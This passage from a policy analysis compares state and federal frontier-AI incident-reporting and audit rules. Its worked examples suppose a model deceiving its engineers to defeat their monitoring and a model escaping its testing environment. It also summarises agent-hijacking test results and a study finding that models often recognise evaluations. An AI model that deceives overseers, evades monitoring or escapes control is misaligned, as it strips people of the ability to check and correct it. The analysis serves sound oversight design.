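CISA's April 2024 proposed rule would treat information as similar if the items on the two reporting forms were functionally equivalent. Deadlines would be similar if the other agency could pass the report to CISA before CISA's deadline. This second test is strict because an agency with its own 72-hour deadline might receive a report in the final hour and have to forward it almost immediately.

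CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent a final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that it was still under review on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, but more than four years after Congress wrote the exception, none of them has avoided a report because of it.

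The final rule may improve on the proposal. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But the text is not public, and the law firm Wiley still listed duplicate reporting as an unresolved concern in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

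CIRCIA could apply directly to frontier developers. If thieves stole a model's weights and someone was injured as a result, a large developer would probably have to report the theft to CISA as a cyberattack and to New York as a critical safety incident. The New York report could not replace the CISA report, because New York is not a federal agency. A report to a new federal AI regulator could replace it only if that regulator had an agreement with CISA.

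States could borrow CIRCIA's requirement that agencies arrange to share reports before any company can stop filing one. This would close the information gap in California's AI clause, but companies would get no relief if the agencies were slow to reach an agreement.

### Drug-factory inspections

A factory in Ireland that makes medicines for Ireland and the United States must meet both countries' standards for good manufacturing practice, which cover matters such as contamination and record-keeping. Until June 2018, Irish inspectors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might both inspect the same factory for much the same things.

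Under the US-EU mutual recognition agreement, the FDA can use a report by Irish inspectors instead of sending its own team, and EU regulators can do the same with FDA reports on American factories. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes the regulators as relying on each other's "factual findings". The agreement recognizes evidence, because the FDA still decides what those findings mean under US law.

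The United States and the European Union first agreed to mutual recognition of drug inspections in 1998, but they never fully implemented that part of the agreement, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

When the EU and the FDA tried again in 2014, they began by assessing each other's inspectors. EU countries already audited one another's inspection agencies, and FDA staff joined those audits as observers. A team led by the British medicines regulator assessed the FDA. In June 2017, the EU confirmed that the FDA had the "capability, capacity and procedures" to inspect at an equivalent level. The FDA approved the European agencies one at a time. It had recognized eight of the 28 member countries when the agreement took effect that November, added Ireland in June 2018, and finished the rest in July 2019. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* now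 lists all 27 current members for human medicines and 18 for veterinary medicines.

The regulators also needed permission to exchange confidential commercial information. A separate agreement allowed the FDA to share it with its European counterparts, according to *MRA*, an article on a drug-manufacturing website.

Recognition under the agreement is not fully automatic. The FDA's approvals apply to routine inspections, so either side may still want its own inspection before it approves a new medicine. Both also keep "the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time", according to European guidance quoted in *No more FDA Inspections in the EU*. Since October 2025, EU regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, but they decide case by case, according to European Medicines Agency guidance (EMA (2026)).

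The order of the steps is the most useful part for AI. A state could first study how a federal body such as CAISI tests models, then use its reports without repeating that study for each new model. The state could still reject a particular report or ask for more testing.

### One audit for five medical-device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program extends this approach to private auditors. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States started a pilot in 2014 and the full program in 2017. A company that sells in all five countries can have one routine audit instead of up to five.

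Private auditing companies check the manufacturer against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management in medical-device companies, and against each country's additional requirements. They grade problems from 1 to 5 and must alert the regulators within five working days if they find a very serious one.

The regulators first approve the auditing companies. Government assessors visit an auditor's offices and watch its staff audit manufacturers. The regulators continue to check the auditor after approval and can withdraw its recognition.

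Each country decides how to use the audits. Since 2019, Canada has required a certificate from the program for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the audit report in place of its own routine inspection, but it still sends inspectors when it suspects a particular problem and before it approves the highest-risk devices.

An AI auditor could similarly examine a developer's records once and answer each government's questions separately. But the Illinois Act doesn't give the state a way to approve auditors in advance, so a federal agency would have little basis for trusting an auditor just because Illinois had accepted its report.

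### What the six arrangements have in common

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they assess first | How information reaches them | How acceptance can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act waiver | EPA | California's standards as a package | California applies for each waiver | EPA has withdrawn one in part; Congress has canceled three |
| Workplace-safety plans | OSHA | State laws, staff and enforcement | Yearly federal evaluations | OSHA withdraws approval |
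| Substituted compliance | CFTC | Foreign rules and the foreign regulator's powers | Notices from the company, and regulators' agreements where they exist | CFTC changes or withdraws its order |
| CIRCIA exception | CISA and another federal agency | Contents and timing of reports, as proposed | The other agency forwards each report | The agencies' agreement ends |
| US-EU drug inspections | FDA and EU regulators, each for its own side | The other side's inspection agencies | Regulators exchange inspection reports | Either side stops recognizing an agency |
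| Single audit for devices | Each regulator for its own use | Private auditing companies | Auditors send reports to the regulators | Regulators stop recognizing an auditor |

By this comparison, the state AI clauses are strongest on who decides, because each names an agency. They are weaker on information sharing, except in New York. Illinois's clause is also weak on withdrawal.

In most of these arrangements, a regulator that relies on another's work can still investigate for itself. This probably makes regulators more willing to rely on each other, because they can still act if they misjudged the other regulator. California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke a designated federal rule, but the state's emergency-services office has no inspectors.

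The arrangements also took a long time to set up. Full recognition of EU drug inspectors came 21 years after the first agreement, and the CFTC took 20 months to approve rules closely related to ones it already accepted. If Congress creates a federal reporting rule, states should start discussing designation with the federal agency while it is drafting the rule.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

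California's authority over cars rests partly on local conditions. The state contains seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone pollution, according to Howell's opinion. The workplace-safety law similarly allows different state standards for nationally sold products only if "compelling local conditions" require them. A frontier model is about as dangerous in Texas as in California, so if Congress copied either test, SB 53 might fail it. California could argue that several of the largest developers are based there, but that does not put its residents at greater risk than anyone else.

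Mutual recognition would also save less for frontier AI than for drugs. Drug regulators could spread years of preparation over a large number of factories, many of them overseas. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, and most will rarely have a critical safety incident to report, so a long mutual assessment might cost governments more than it saved developers. It may be enough for a developer to send every regulator the same incident report, with a short supplement where a state asks for more.

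Frontier AI also changes faster than these arrangements can. If California took 20 months to study a federal testing program, developers would probably have replaced the models the program was designed to test.

The most serious difference is that frontier AI has no settled technical standards. A laboratory measures a car's emissions by running it through a fixed pattern of speeds and weighing the pollutants per mile, so a second laboratory should get nearly the same answer. The medical device regulators could share an audit because they already had ISO 13485, which the FDA's own quality rules have incorporated since February 2026.

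No comparable test exists for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An evaluation's result depends on the questions, the tools the evaluator gives the model, the number of attempts, and the effort put into getting the best performance out of it. Two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making an obvious mistake. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems published in 2023, covers how a company organizes its work but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

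The state laws don't fill this gap, because each developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own frontier AI framework. An auditor could find that two companies had followed their frameworks even if one had released a model that the other would have considered too dangerous to release. A second government that accepted both audits would learn that each company had followed its own framework, but not whether the two models were equally safe.

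This matters less for incident reports, which mainly describe what happened and when. Two governments can compare their definitions and deadlines without agreeing on how to measure a model's abilities. Deception incidents are the exception, because the developer has to judge whether the model's behavior shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

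## When is a federal reporting rule substantially equivalent to a state one?

Incident-reporting rules are easier to compare than safety tests, but the three state laws give no method for comparing them. A state agency can designate a federal rule only if the rule's reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. The statutes do not rank the parts of a reporting rule or specify what an agency should do when the federal rule is stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

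The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was stricter than California's SB 53 on stolen model weights and possibly much weaker on deceptive models. The July FRONTIER Act fixed most of the draft's weaknesses.

### Two tests

An agency could compare the rules element by element. A reporting rule has seven main elements: who reports, what triggers a report, when the reporting period starts, the deadline, the recipient, the content and the penalty. Under this test, a federal rule is substantially equivalent only if it comes close to the state rule, or exceeds it, on every important element.

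Alternatively, the agency could ask whether the federal rule would, overall, give governments about as much warning of the same dangers, so that a strength could make up for a weakness. Suppose a federal rule covered every incident on New York's list, and also thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, but allowed five days for a report where New York allows 72 hours. The deadline would make it fail an element-by-element test, but on an overall test New York might decide that the extra warnings were worth a two-day delay.

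The wording favors the element-by-element test. The clauses compare the federal "standards or requirements" with the state's, and they lack a phrase like "in the aggregate", which Congress used when it let California compare its car standards as a package. Each state law also defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". If a federal rule left one out, it would have no standard for reporting that kind, and the agency would have nothing to call equivalent. "Substantially" must still allow some shortfall. It could reasonably excuse a deadline of 80 hours instead of 72, but probably not a missing kind of incident.

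This reading is an inference from the text, so parties to a dispute could argue for different tests. A developer asking an Illinois court to order a designation would argue for the overall test, while a safety group challenging a lenient designation in California would argue for the stricter one. New York's office could settle which test applies in its own state, because the New York State Senate's text gives it general rulemaking power. California's office could at least explain its method in the regulation that designates a federal rule.

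Two of the seven elements barely matter for designation. A different recipient should not disqualify a federal rule, because the rule need not require reports to the state, and a missing penalty should not disqualify it either, because even voluntary guidance can qualify. In New York, even the content of the report may not count, because the clause there compares federal rules with subdivision 3 of the reporting section, which sets the deadlines, while subdivision 1 lists what a report must include.

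### The five texts compared

The last column follows the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Element | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Same | Same | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue | Every frontier developer |
| Trigger: theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same | Always | Always |
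| Trigger: loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same | Always | Always |
| Trigger: harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Trigger: model deceives its developer | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Not listed | Same as the states |
| Trigger: failed risk mitigation | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
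| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Discovery | Reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | Same | Same | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency | Same as the June draft |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | CAISI; state attorneys general can opt in | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general can opt in |
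| Content | Date, reasons, short description, internal use | Same | Same items on the form | Date, reasons, internal use, other information about the incident | Same as the June draft, plus anything Commerce adds by regulation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only | Same as New York | $1 million for each day | $1 million for each day |

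A state would lose little from the June draft's revenue floor. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue would have no federal duty, but it would still have to report to the state unless it chose to rely on the federal rule. A developer that made that choice might claim that it complied because no federal requirements applied to it. A court would probably reject this claim, since the state clauses are for developers that actually comply with a federal rule or meet its standards.

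The federal draft directs the 24-hour report of imminent danger to a law enforcement agency. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and Future of Privacy Forum both incorrectly describe the report as going to CAISI. The states accept any appropriate authority, so a developer whose model had helped someone release a pathogen could call a health department. This difference is too small to prevent the federal and state rules from being substantially equivalent.

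More seriously, both federal texts require the ordinary report "except as provided in" the rule on imminent danger. A developer could argue that once it had called the police, it did not have to report to the Commerce Department, which might then never learn of the most urgent incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a similar ambiguity, because their ordinary deadlines are "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The Illinois text has no such wording, so Illinois could reasonably want the federal wording clarified before it accepted the federal rule.

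The June draft's penalties for a late incident report seem harsher than those in the state laws, although Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the draft's penalties may be more lenient. If a large developer filed ten days late, New York could seek at most $1 million for a first violation, while the federal government could seek up to $10 million because each day would count as a separate violation. Both federal texts would also allow penalties against smaller frontier developers, which the state penalty sections do not cover.

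### A deception discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a model has been deceiving them to defeat their monitoring. The deception happened in ordinary internal use, outside any test designed to provoke it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt. Suppose also that each federal text is in force alongside the state laws.

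| Time | What is due |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 2, 9:00 a.m. | Notice to an authority, but only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday, February 4, 9:00 a.m. | Reports to New York's office and to both Illinois recipients; report to Commerce under the July FRONTIER Act |
| Tuesday, February 16 | Report to California; report to CAISI under the June draft, if the draft covers the deception at all |

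The June draft's definition does not mention this kind of deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum found. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the definition lists three events: unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of model weights; "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures"; and loss of control.

The developer might still have to report, because the second event might cover the deception. Monitoring is a way of reducing risk, and this model defeated it. The developer would answer that a model's own measures are the safeguards built into it, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and don't include the company's monitoring. It could add that such a broad reading would make every successful jailbreak reportable. It would also deny having lost control of a model that it could still switch off. The draft does not define the phrase, so the federal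 rule would either require a report by February 16 or not require one at all. Commerce could have resolved this with a regulation, but a state would need the answer before designating the rule.

The June draft matches California's rule on the deadline and on when the clock starts, and may or may not match it on the trigger. Under an element-by-element test, New York and Illinois would have to reject the draft because of its deadline. Even under an overall test, neither state seems likely to accept a report 12 days late.

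The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a deception trigger worded almost identically to the states' and a 72-hour deadline. Its reporting rule should satisfy both tests in California and New York, but Illinois would still have to check its separate conditions, including the one on audits. The bill may leave a gap because it covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". If a model deceived its developer in testing before release, the developer might claim that nobody had yet used it in commerce. That claim would probably fail because courts usually read such language broadly.

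New York's 72-hour deadline can also cause disputes. It runs either from a "determination" that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, and the act does not specify which applies when the two differ. If the company's safety committee formally found an incident at 3:00 p.m. on Wednesday, the company might argue that it had until 3:00 p.m. on Saturday to report. New York would answer that the engineers had the facts on Monday, and that the reasonable-belief trigger would be pointless if developers could always wait for a committee.

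An agency should consider both the length of a reporting deadline and the event that starts it. A federal rule requiring a report within 48 hours of a formal determination could allow later reports than Illinois's 72-hour rule. If a company took ten days to make its determination, the report would not be due until day 12.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose instead that the developer learns on the same Monday that an outsider has copied the model's weights. None of the three state laws requires a report, because nobody was hurt. Both federal texts require one, by February 4 under the July bill and by February 16 under the June draft.

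The rules probably also differ on a loss of control that harms no one. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin describes an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and calls this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". If the breakout injured no one and involved no deception of the kind the states list, SB 53 would not require a report, but the July bill probably would.

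The June draft's definition is broader than the states' here, but besides its gap on deception, it does not list harm from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer releases a model with no safeguards against cyberattacks, and the model, acting without human oversight, shuts down a hospital network and causes 60 deaths. All three states would require a report. The June draft might not, because nobody has stolen the weights, the developer may still be able to control the model, and no risk-mitigation measure has failed, since the developer had none. Read literally, the draft would require fewer reports from a developer with fewer safeguards, though CAISI would surely resist that reading.

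The June draft is stricter than SB 53 on theft and loss of control, equal on timing, and weaker on catastrophic harm and perhaps on deception. California could defend accepting the draft as equivalent if the rules are compared overall, because the state would lose one kind of early warning and gain two others, but not if they are compared element by element. Refusing would be the safer decision, because deception is the only incident on California's list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

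The broader federal triggers would also affect developers that chose to rely on a designated rule. Under SB 53, such a developer could break state law by not telling Commerce about a harmless theft, even though SB 53 on its own does not require developers to report one.

### Accepting part of a federal rule

If Congress enacted the June definition, California's office could try a partial designation, accepting the federal rule for stolen weights and loss of control while still requiring developers to report deception and catastrophic harm directly to the state. Under that designation, the developer in the Monday example would still have to report the deception to California by February 16. If a theft of weights had injured someone, a report to CAISI would be enough.

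It is unclear whether the office can designate a federal law for only some incidents. The clause lets it designate a federal law that meets the conditions, and does not mention partial designation. An opponent would argue that a rule missing two of the four incidents fails the equivalence condition, so the office cannot designate it at all. The office would reply that the power to excuse developers from the whole state duty should include the power to excuse them from part of it. That is a decent argument, and New York could make it more confidently because it has general rulemaking power. Partial designation would be hardest in Illinois, where a rule must also meet the conditions on audits and catastrophic risk.

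Under the existing clauses, a developer that relies on a federal rule counts as complying with the state duty "to the extent" that it meets the federal standards, a phrase that can be read in two ways. Suppose California designated the June rule in full, and the rule did not cover deception. On one reading, a developer that did everything CAISI required would have met its whole duty to California, and state law would no longer require it to report deception. On the other, the developer would count as complying only for the kinds of incident that the federal rule covers, and would still have to report deception to California.

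An agency should insist on every element under the first reading, but it can accept a missing trigger under the second, because every designation is already partial. Agencies could state which reading they follow when they designate a rule, although a court might disagree. The legislatures could remove the doubt by allowing designation "for one or more categories of critical safety incident".

Partial designation cannot fix a deadline that is too long. If New York accepted the June rule only for thefts that caused injuries, those reports could still arrive 12 days late.

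### One form for every government

A common reporting form would save less work than designation but would be much easier to arrange. Each state law directs an agency to set up a way to report incidents, and all three require the same four items. The two federal texts require nearly the same information. The state agencies could agree on one form without new legislation. Commerce could adopt it too under the July bill, which lets the Under Secretary set the format of reports.

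The form would need a few extra boxes:

- when the developer learned the facts, and when it made any formal determination;
- which events on each government's list the incident matches;
- whether anyone died or was injured;
- whether the developer has given a 24-hour notice, and to whom.

In the deception example, the developer would complete the form once and send it before 9:00 a.m. on Thursday to California, New York, both Illinois recipients and the federal agency. Each government would then apply its own definition. The states would be recognizing evidence, so none would have to decide whether the federal rule was equivalent to its own. The developer would lose the extra time that California allows, but all three states let it file an amended report when it learns more.

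The common form could create a confidentiality problem when an incident falls outside state law. The three states exempt reports of a "critical safety incident" from their public-records laws, but a theft of weights that hurts nobody does not meet their definition. If a developer sent the form to all three states anyway, a journalist could request it and argue that the exemption did not apply. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might protect some details. A developer would therefore have good reason to report a harmless theft only to the federal agency, but the legislatures could address this by extending the exemption to any incident report submitted on the common form.

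## Can an audit or evaluation made for one government serve the other?

A frontier developer can already give several governments much of the same evidence, because the state laws rarely restrict where a document comes from or who else receives it. Reuse is harder when the federal government holds the test results, or when two governments define an audit differently. A federally licensed auditor could probably satisfy Illinois by adding a few pages to its report, but an auditor who met only Illinois's requirements could not have satisfied the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

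### System cards

System cards are the easiest evidence to reuse. All three states accept a system card as the transparency report, so a developer can publish one card on its website for all of them without agency approval. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

The June draft would have required almost the same facts (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). It had no clause on system cards, but it required only "a report" containing the listed information, so a card would probably have qualified. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for these reports, in which case developers would probably have written one card to the federal standard and used it everywhere.

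The July FRONTIER Act contained an exception that the state laws lack. Suppose a developer gave a few power companies confidential early access to a model so that they could fix flaws in their networks. Under the U.S. House text, the developer could have sent its report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and delayed publication until a wider release. The state laws allow redactions for cybersecurity but no delay, so the developer would still have had to publish a card wherever those laws remained in force.

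A developer that uses one card everywhere can also break several laws with one false sentence. The federal texts penalize a developer that knowingly makes an inaccurate statement in its report. The states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A sincere but careless error could therefore violate California law but not the federal rule.

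### Federal tests by CAISI and the NSA

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and CAISI runs both kinds. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its agreements with the five developers are voluntary.

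In June 2026 the White House added another voluntary program by executive order. According to Future of Privacy Forum, it lets certain frontier developers share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessment. Bullock writes that the National Security Agency (NSA) heads the program and that it concerns models' offensive cyber capabilities.

None of the three state laws gives a state access to results from either program. An NSA assessment of a model's hacking ability would probably be classified, at least in its details. Under a 2010 executive order, federal agencies can give state officials security clearances, normally up to the Secret level, but a clearance doesn't entitle an official to see a particular report.

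CAISI's results are less likely to be classified, but they may contain company secrets. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. CAISI would therefore want the developer's consent before sending a state anything sensitive.

CAISI publishes some evaluations, which a state could use without asking anyone. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because the company had released its models for anyone to download.

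The state laws can also indirectly reveal the results of confidential tests. A large developer must summarize the results of risk assessments under its frontier AI framework. If the framework includes CAISI's testing in those assessments, the summary should cover what CAISI found, apart from redactions. A developer could avoid this by leaving CAISI's testing out of its framework, but it would still have to disclose to what extent third-party evaluators took part. In California, a secrecy term in a CAISI agreement might also override the duty to disclose, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

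Even if a state obtained a good federal result, it could not treat that result as proof of compliance. The states require each developer to follow the framework that developer wrote, whatever CAISI or the NSA concludes about the model.

Section 102(d) of the June draft would have restricted states further. It would have prohibited federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information about it that a company had given CAISI. If a developer had given CAISI logs showing that a model had evaded its monitoring, California could not have used them to seek a penalty, even if the developer had agreed to let California read them.

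The ban was presumably meant to encourage developers to be candid. It is unclear whether the ban covered CAISI's test results, since CAISI would have produced those itself. A developer would have argued that any result from running its model reveals information the developer supplied. The July bill contained no such ban.

### When is a test result good enough to reuse?

A state that wants to rely on CAISI's work has to know which model CAISI tested. Fine-tuning after the test could add dangerous abilities or weaken the model's refusals. A developer could also remove a filter that blocks harmful answers without changing the model itself. A test with the safeguards switched off would still be good evidence of what the model can do, but it wouldn't show whether the released product is safe.

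Under the July bill, an emergency order on a dangerous model would also have applied to modified versions of it unless the order provided otherwise. That default is sensible because fine-tuning may not remove the danger. A finding that a model is safe should not extend to modified versions by default, because fine-tuning could make the model unsafe.

The effort testers put in can greatly change the result. In January 2025, the AI Safety Institute published an experiment on hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from an existing benchmark worked 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack that testers developed worked 81 percent of the time. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

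The model is now old, so these percentages are of little use for judging current models. But a state that had received only the 11 percent figure would have badly underestimated the risk. Any result that a second government will rely on should therefore come with the methods, including the tools, the number of attempts, and the testers' time and expertise. CAISI could withhold the dangerous details, such as the exact questions about making a pathogen.

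Testers should also disclose whether the model seemed to recognize the test. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, so its good behavior would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets to see whether models could distinguish tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

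Results also go out of date, even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers find new ways around safeguards. The July bill would have required a licensed auditor to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information had invalidated its earlier finding of acceptable risk. A state relying on a federal test would need a similar warning.

Finally, the federal test and the state law must cover the same danger. The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk included help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. The state definitions include a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An NSA test of how much a model helps human hackers could therefore matter greatly for national security but have little bearing on state law. A test of whether the model can attack a network by itself would be relevant to both national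 security and state law.

The definitions differ for biological weapons too. The state definitions require "expert-level assistance", while the July bill covered any assistance that is not publicly available. If CAISI found that a model gave no such assistance, a state could reasonably conclude that it gave no expert-level assistance, but if CAISI found some, the state would still have to determine whether it was expert-level.

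### The Illinois and federal audits

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as the closest state parallel to the audit in the June draft. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly text with that draft.

| | Illinois Act | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements? | Has the developer complied with the federal rules, and do its precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
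| Frequency | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
| Auditor's qualifications | "Demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier safety; no license | License from CAISI, which must approve the auditor's proposed methods |
| Independence | Neither company has a financial interest in the other; pay cannot depend on the results | Independence from the AI industry, with CAISI rules on conflicts and funding |
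| Access | All materials reasonably necessary; developer can restrict copying and note-taking | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems; restrictions must be narrow, and the report must describe any material ones |
| Output | Report on compliance; developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | Report to CAISI on compliance and adequacy, with recommended corrections; developer responds to CAISI within 30 days |
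| Use by regulators | Agency and attorney general receive the redacted report | CAISI can order extra audits; state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports |

The most important difference between the two audits is what the auditor must judge. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new pathogen without any human help. A developer that follows this framework faithfully could pass the Illinois audit. The federal auditor would also have to judge whether that threshold, and the precautions attached to it, were adequate.

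Virginia has considered something closer to the federal approach. Earlier versions of its SB 384 would have licensed verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the version the state enacted this year only directs a state commission to study the idea.

### Could one audit satisfy both?

Suppose Congress adopted the June draft's audit but left the Illinois audit in force. A federally licensed auditor would almost certainly have the competence that Illinois requires, and the Illinois Act does not prevent an auditor from doing both jobs at once. The auditor would already have examined the developer's framework, staff and systems. For Illinois, it would have to add:

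- a finding on compliance with section 10, including the machine-readable summaries and the regular internal-use summaries sent to the state agency;
- a check on misleading statements that covers careless errors as well as deliberate ones;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit and the procedures for managing their conflicts of interest.

The contract would have to meet Illinois's rules on pay and financial interests. The developer would then have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. Only one of the two federal audits each year would need the Illinois additions.

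This wouldn't depend on Illinois's equivalence clause. The auditor would apply Illinois law directly, so the state agency would not have to decide whether the federal audit rule was equivalent to its own.

A finished Illinois audit would not work for CAISI. A developer could not submit it if the auditor had no federal license, and the report would not have assessed whether the developer's precautions were adequate. CAISI could still read the report as background.

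The July bill split the federal audit into two requirements. The first would have applied to every large developer and called for a yearly compliance audit, and its wording follows the Illinois Act almost line by line. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a licensed organization to assess their precautions and report at least every six months.

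Despite the similar wording, the July compliance audit would not have been enough for Illinois by itself, because it covered only the developer's framework, not everything in section 10. The bill's list of framework topics also omitted managing the risk from internal use, which all three states include. An auditor would therefore have had to do some extra checking as well as extra writing.

A combined audit is useful only if the Illinois audit survives preemption, as it should under the latest bills.

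The White House's SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A report finished in early 2027 would be too early to count for Illinois, whose audit requirement begins in 2028, but developers could start preparing now by writing Illinois's rules on access, pay and publication into their auditors' contracts and finding out whether they work.

### Are the Illinois auditors too weak?

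Bullock expects the Illinois audit to reward lenient auditors, because developers will pay the auditors and the state has no explicit power to make rules for them. He thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage developers from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. He calls the audit provisions "well designed" but argues that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex program for out-of-state technology companies.

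The Illinois Act partly addresses this concern by banning financial interests between the two companies and pay that depends on the results, but an auditor that wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Publication is a better answer because researchers and journalists could compare the reports and notice if one auditor never found a problem. But the developer redacts the reports, and the Act does not entitle even the state agency to the full version.

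Developers would also have chosen and paid their auditors under the June draft. The difference is that CAISI could have revoked an auditor's license, and would have had to if the models the auditor had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk reduction.

The June draft would also have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. That would have removed the threat of such lawsuits, the only deterrent Bullock sees in Illinois, so the federal design would have depended heavily on CAISI. The July bill kept the immunity for licensed organizations, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

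An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defends private auditors as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be true, but it is an argument for private auditing in general, including by Illinois's auditors, and it doesn't address Bullock's concern about who supervises the auditors.

Bullock also found that the June draft might have let a developer hire an auditor and give it access without having to act on its recommendations. He wrote that Trahan's office seemed willing to fix this weakness. The July bill would have required the auditor to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it still did not clearly require developers to carry out ordinary recommendations.

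According to the release announcing the July bill, carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors had reworked the text to "sharpen its auditing and reporting provisions". Bullock praised the result but said it still had flaws. One flaw may be that the yearly compliance audit copied Illinois in allowing unlicensed auditors. A developer below the $5 billion revenue threshold would have faced only that audit, so Bullock's criticism of Illinois would apply almost unchanged in that case.

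He is probably right about the incentives, but a published yearly audit is still better than none. A federal licensing system could also help Illinois without displacing its law. If the largest developers had to hire licensed auditors, they would have good reason to use the same ones for their Illinois audits, and the state would benefit from CAISI's supervision.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

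A large developer can send the same summary of its internal-use risks to all three states, because the states do not prescribe different contents. It can also follow one schedule for all three.

The July bill would have required a similar summary every three months, so a fourth copy could have gone to Commerce. The June draft directed CAISI to set up a confidential way to submit reports on these risks but did not clearly require developers to send any.

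A summary may not be enough for a government that wants to check the developer's reasoning. The states do not require developers to attach the underlying assessment, so a state that received a finding of "no material increase in risk" could not tell how hard the developer had looked. An Illinois auditor, however, can demand the materials reasonably necessary to check the developer's compliance with section 10, which includes the duty to send these summaries. The auditor might therefore see the full assessment even though the state agency receives only a summary.

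### Who can share what?

The states differ in their powers to share this evidence. Section 22757.13(e) of SB 53 lets California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The clause, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), does not mention internal-use summaries. SB 53 also limits access to reports on internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. It is therefore unclear whether California could legally send a summary to CAISI without the developer's consent.

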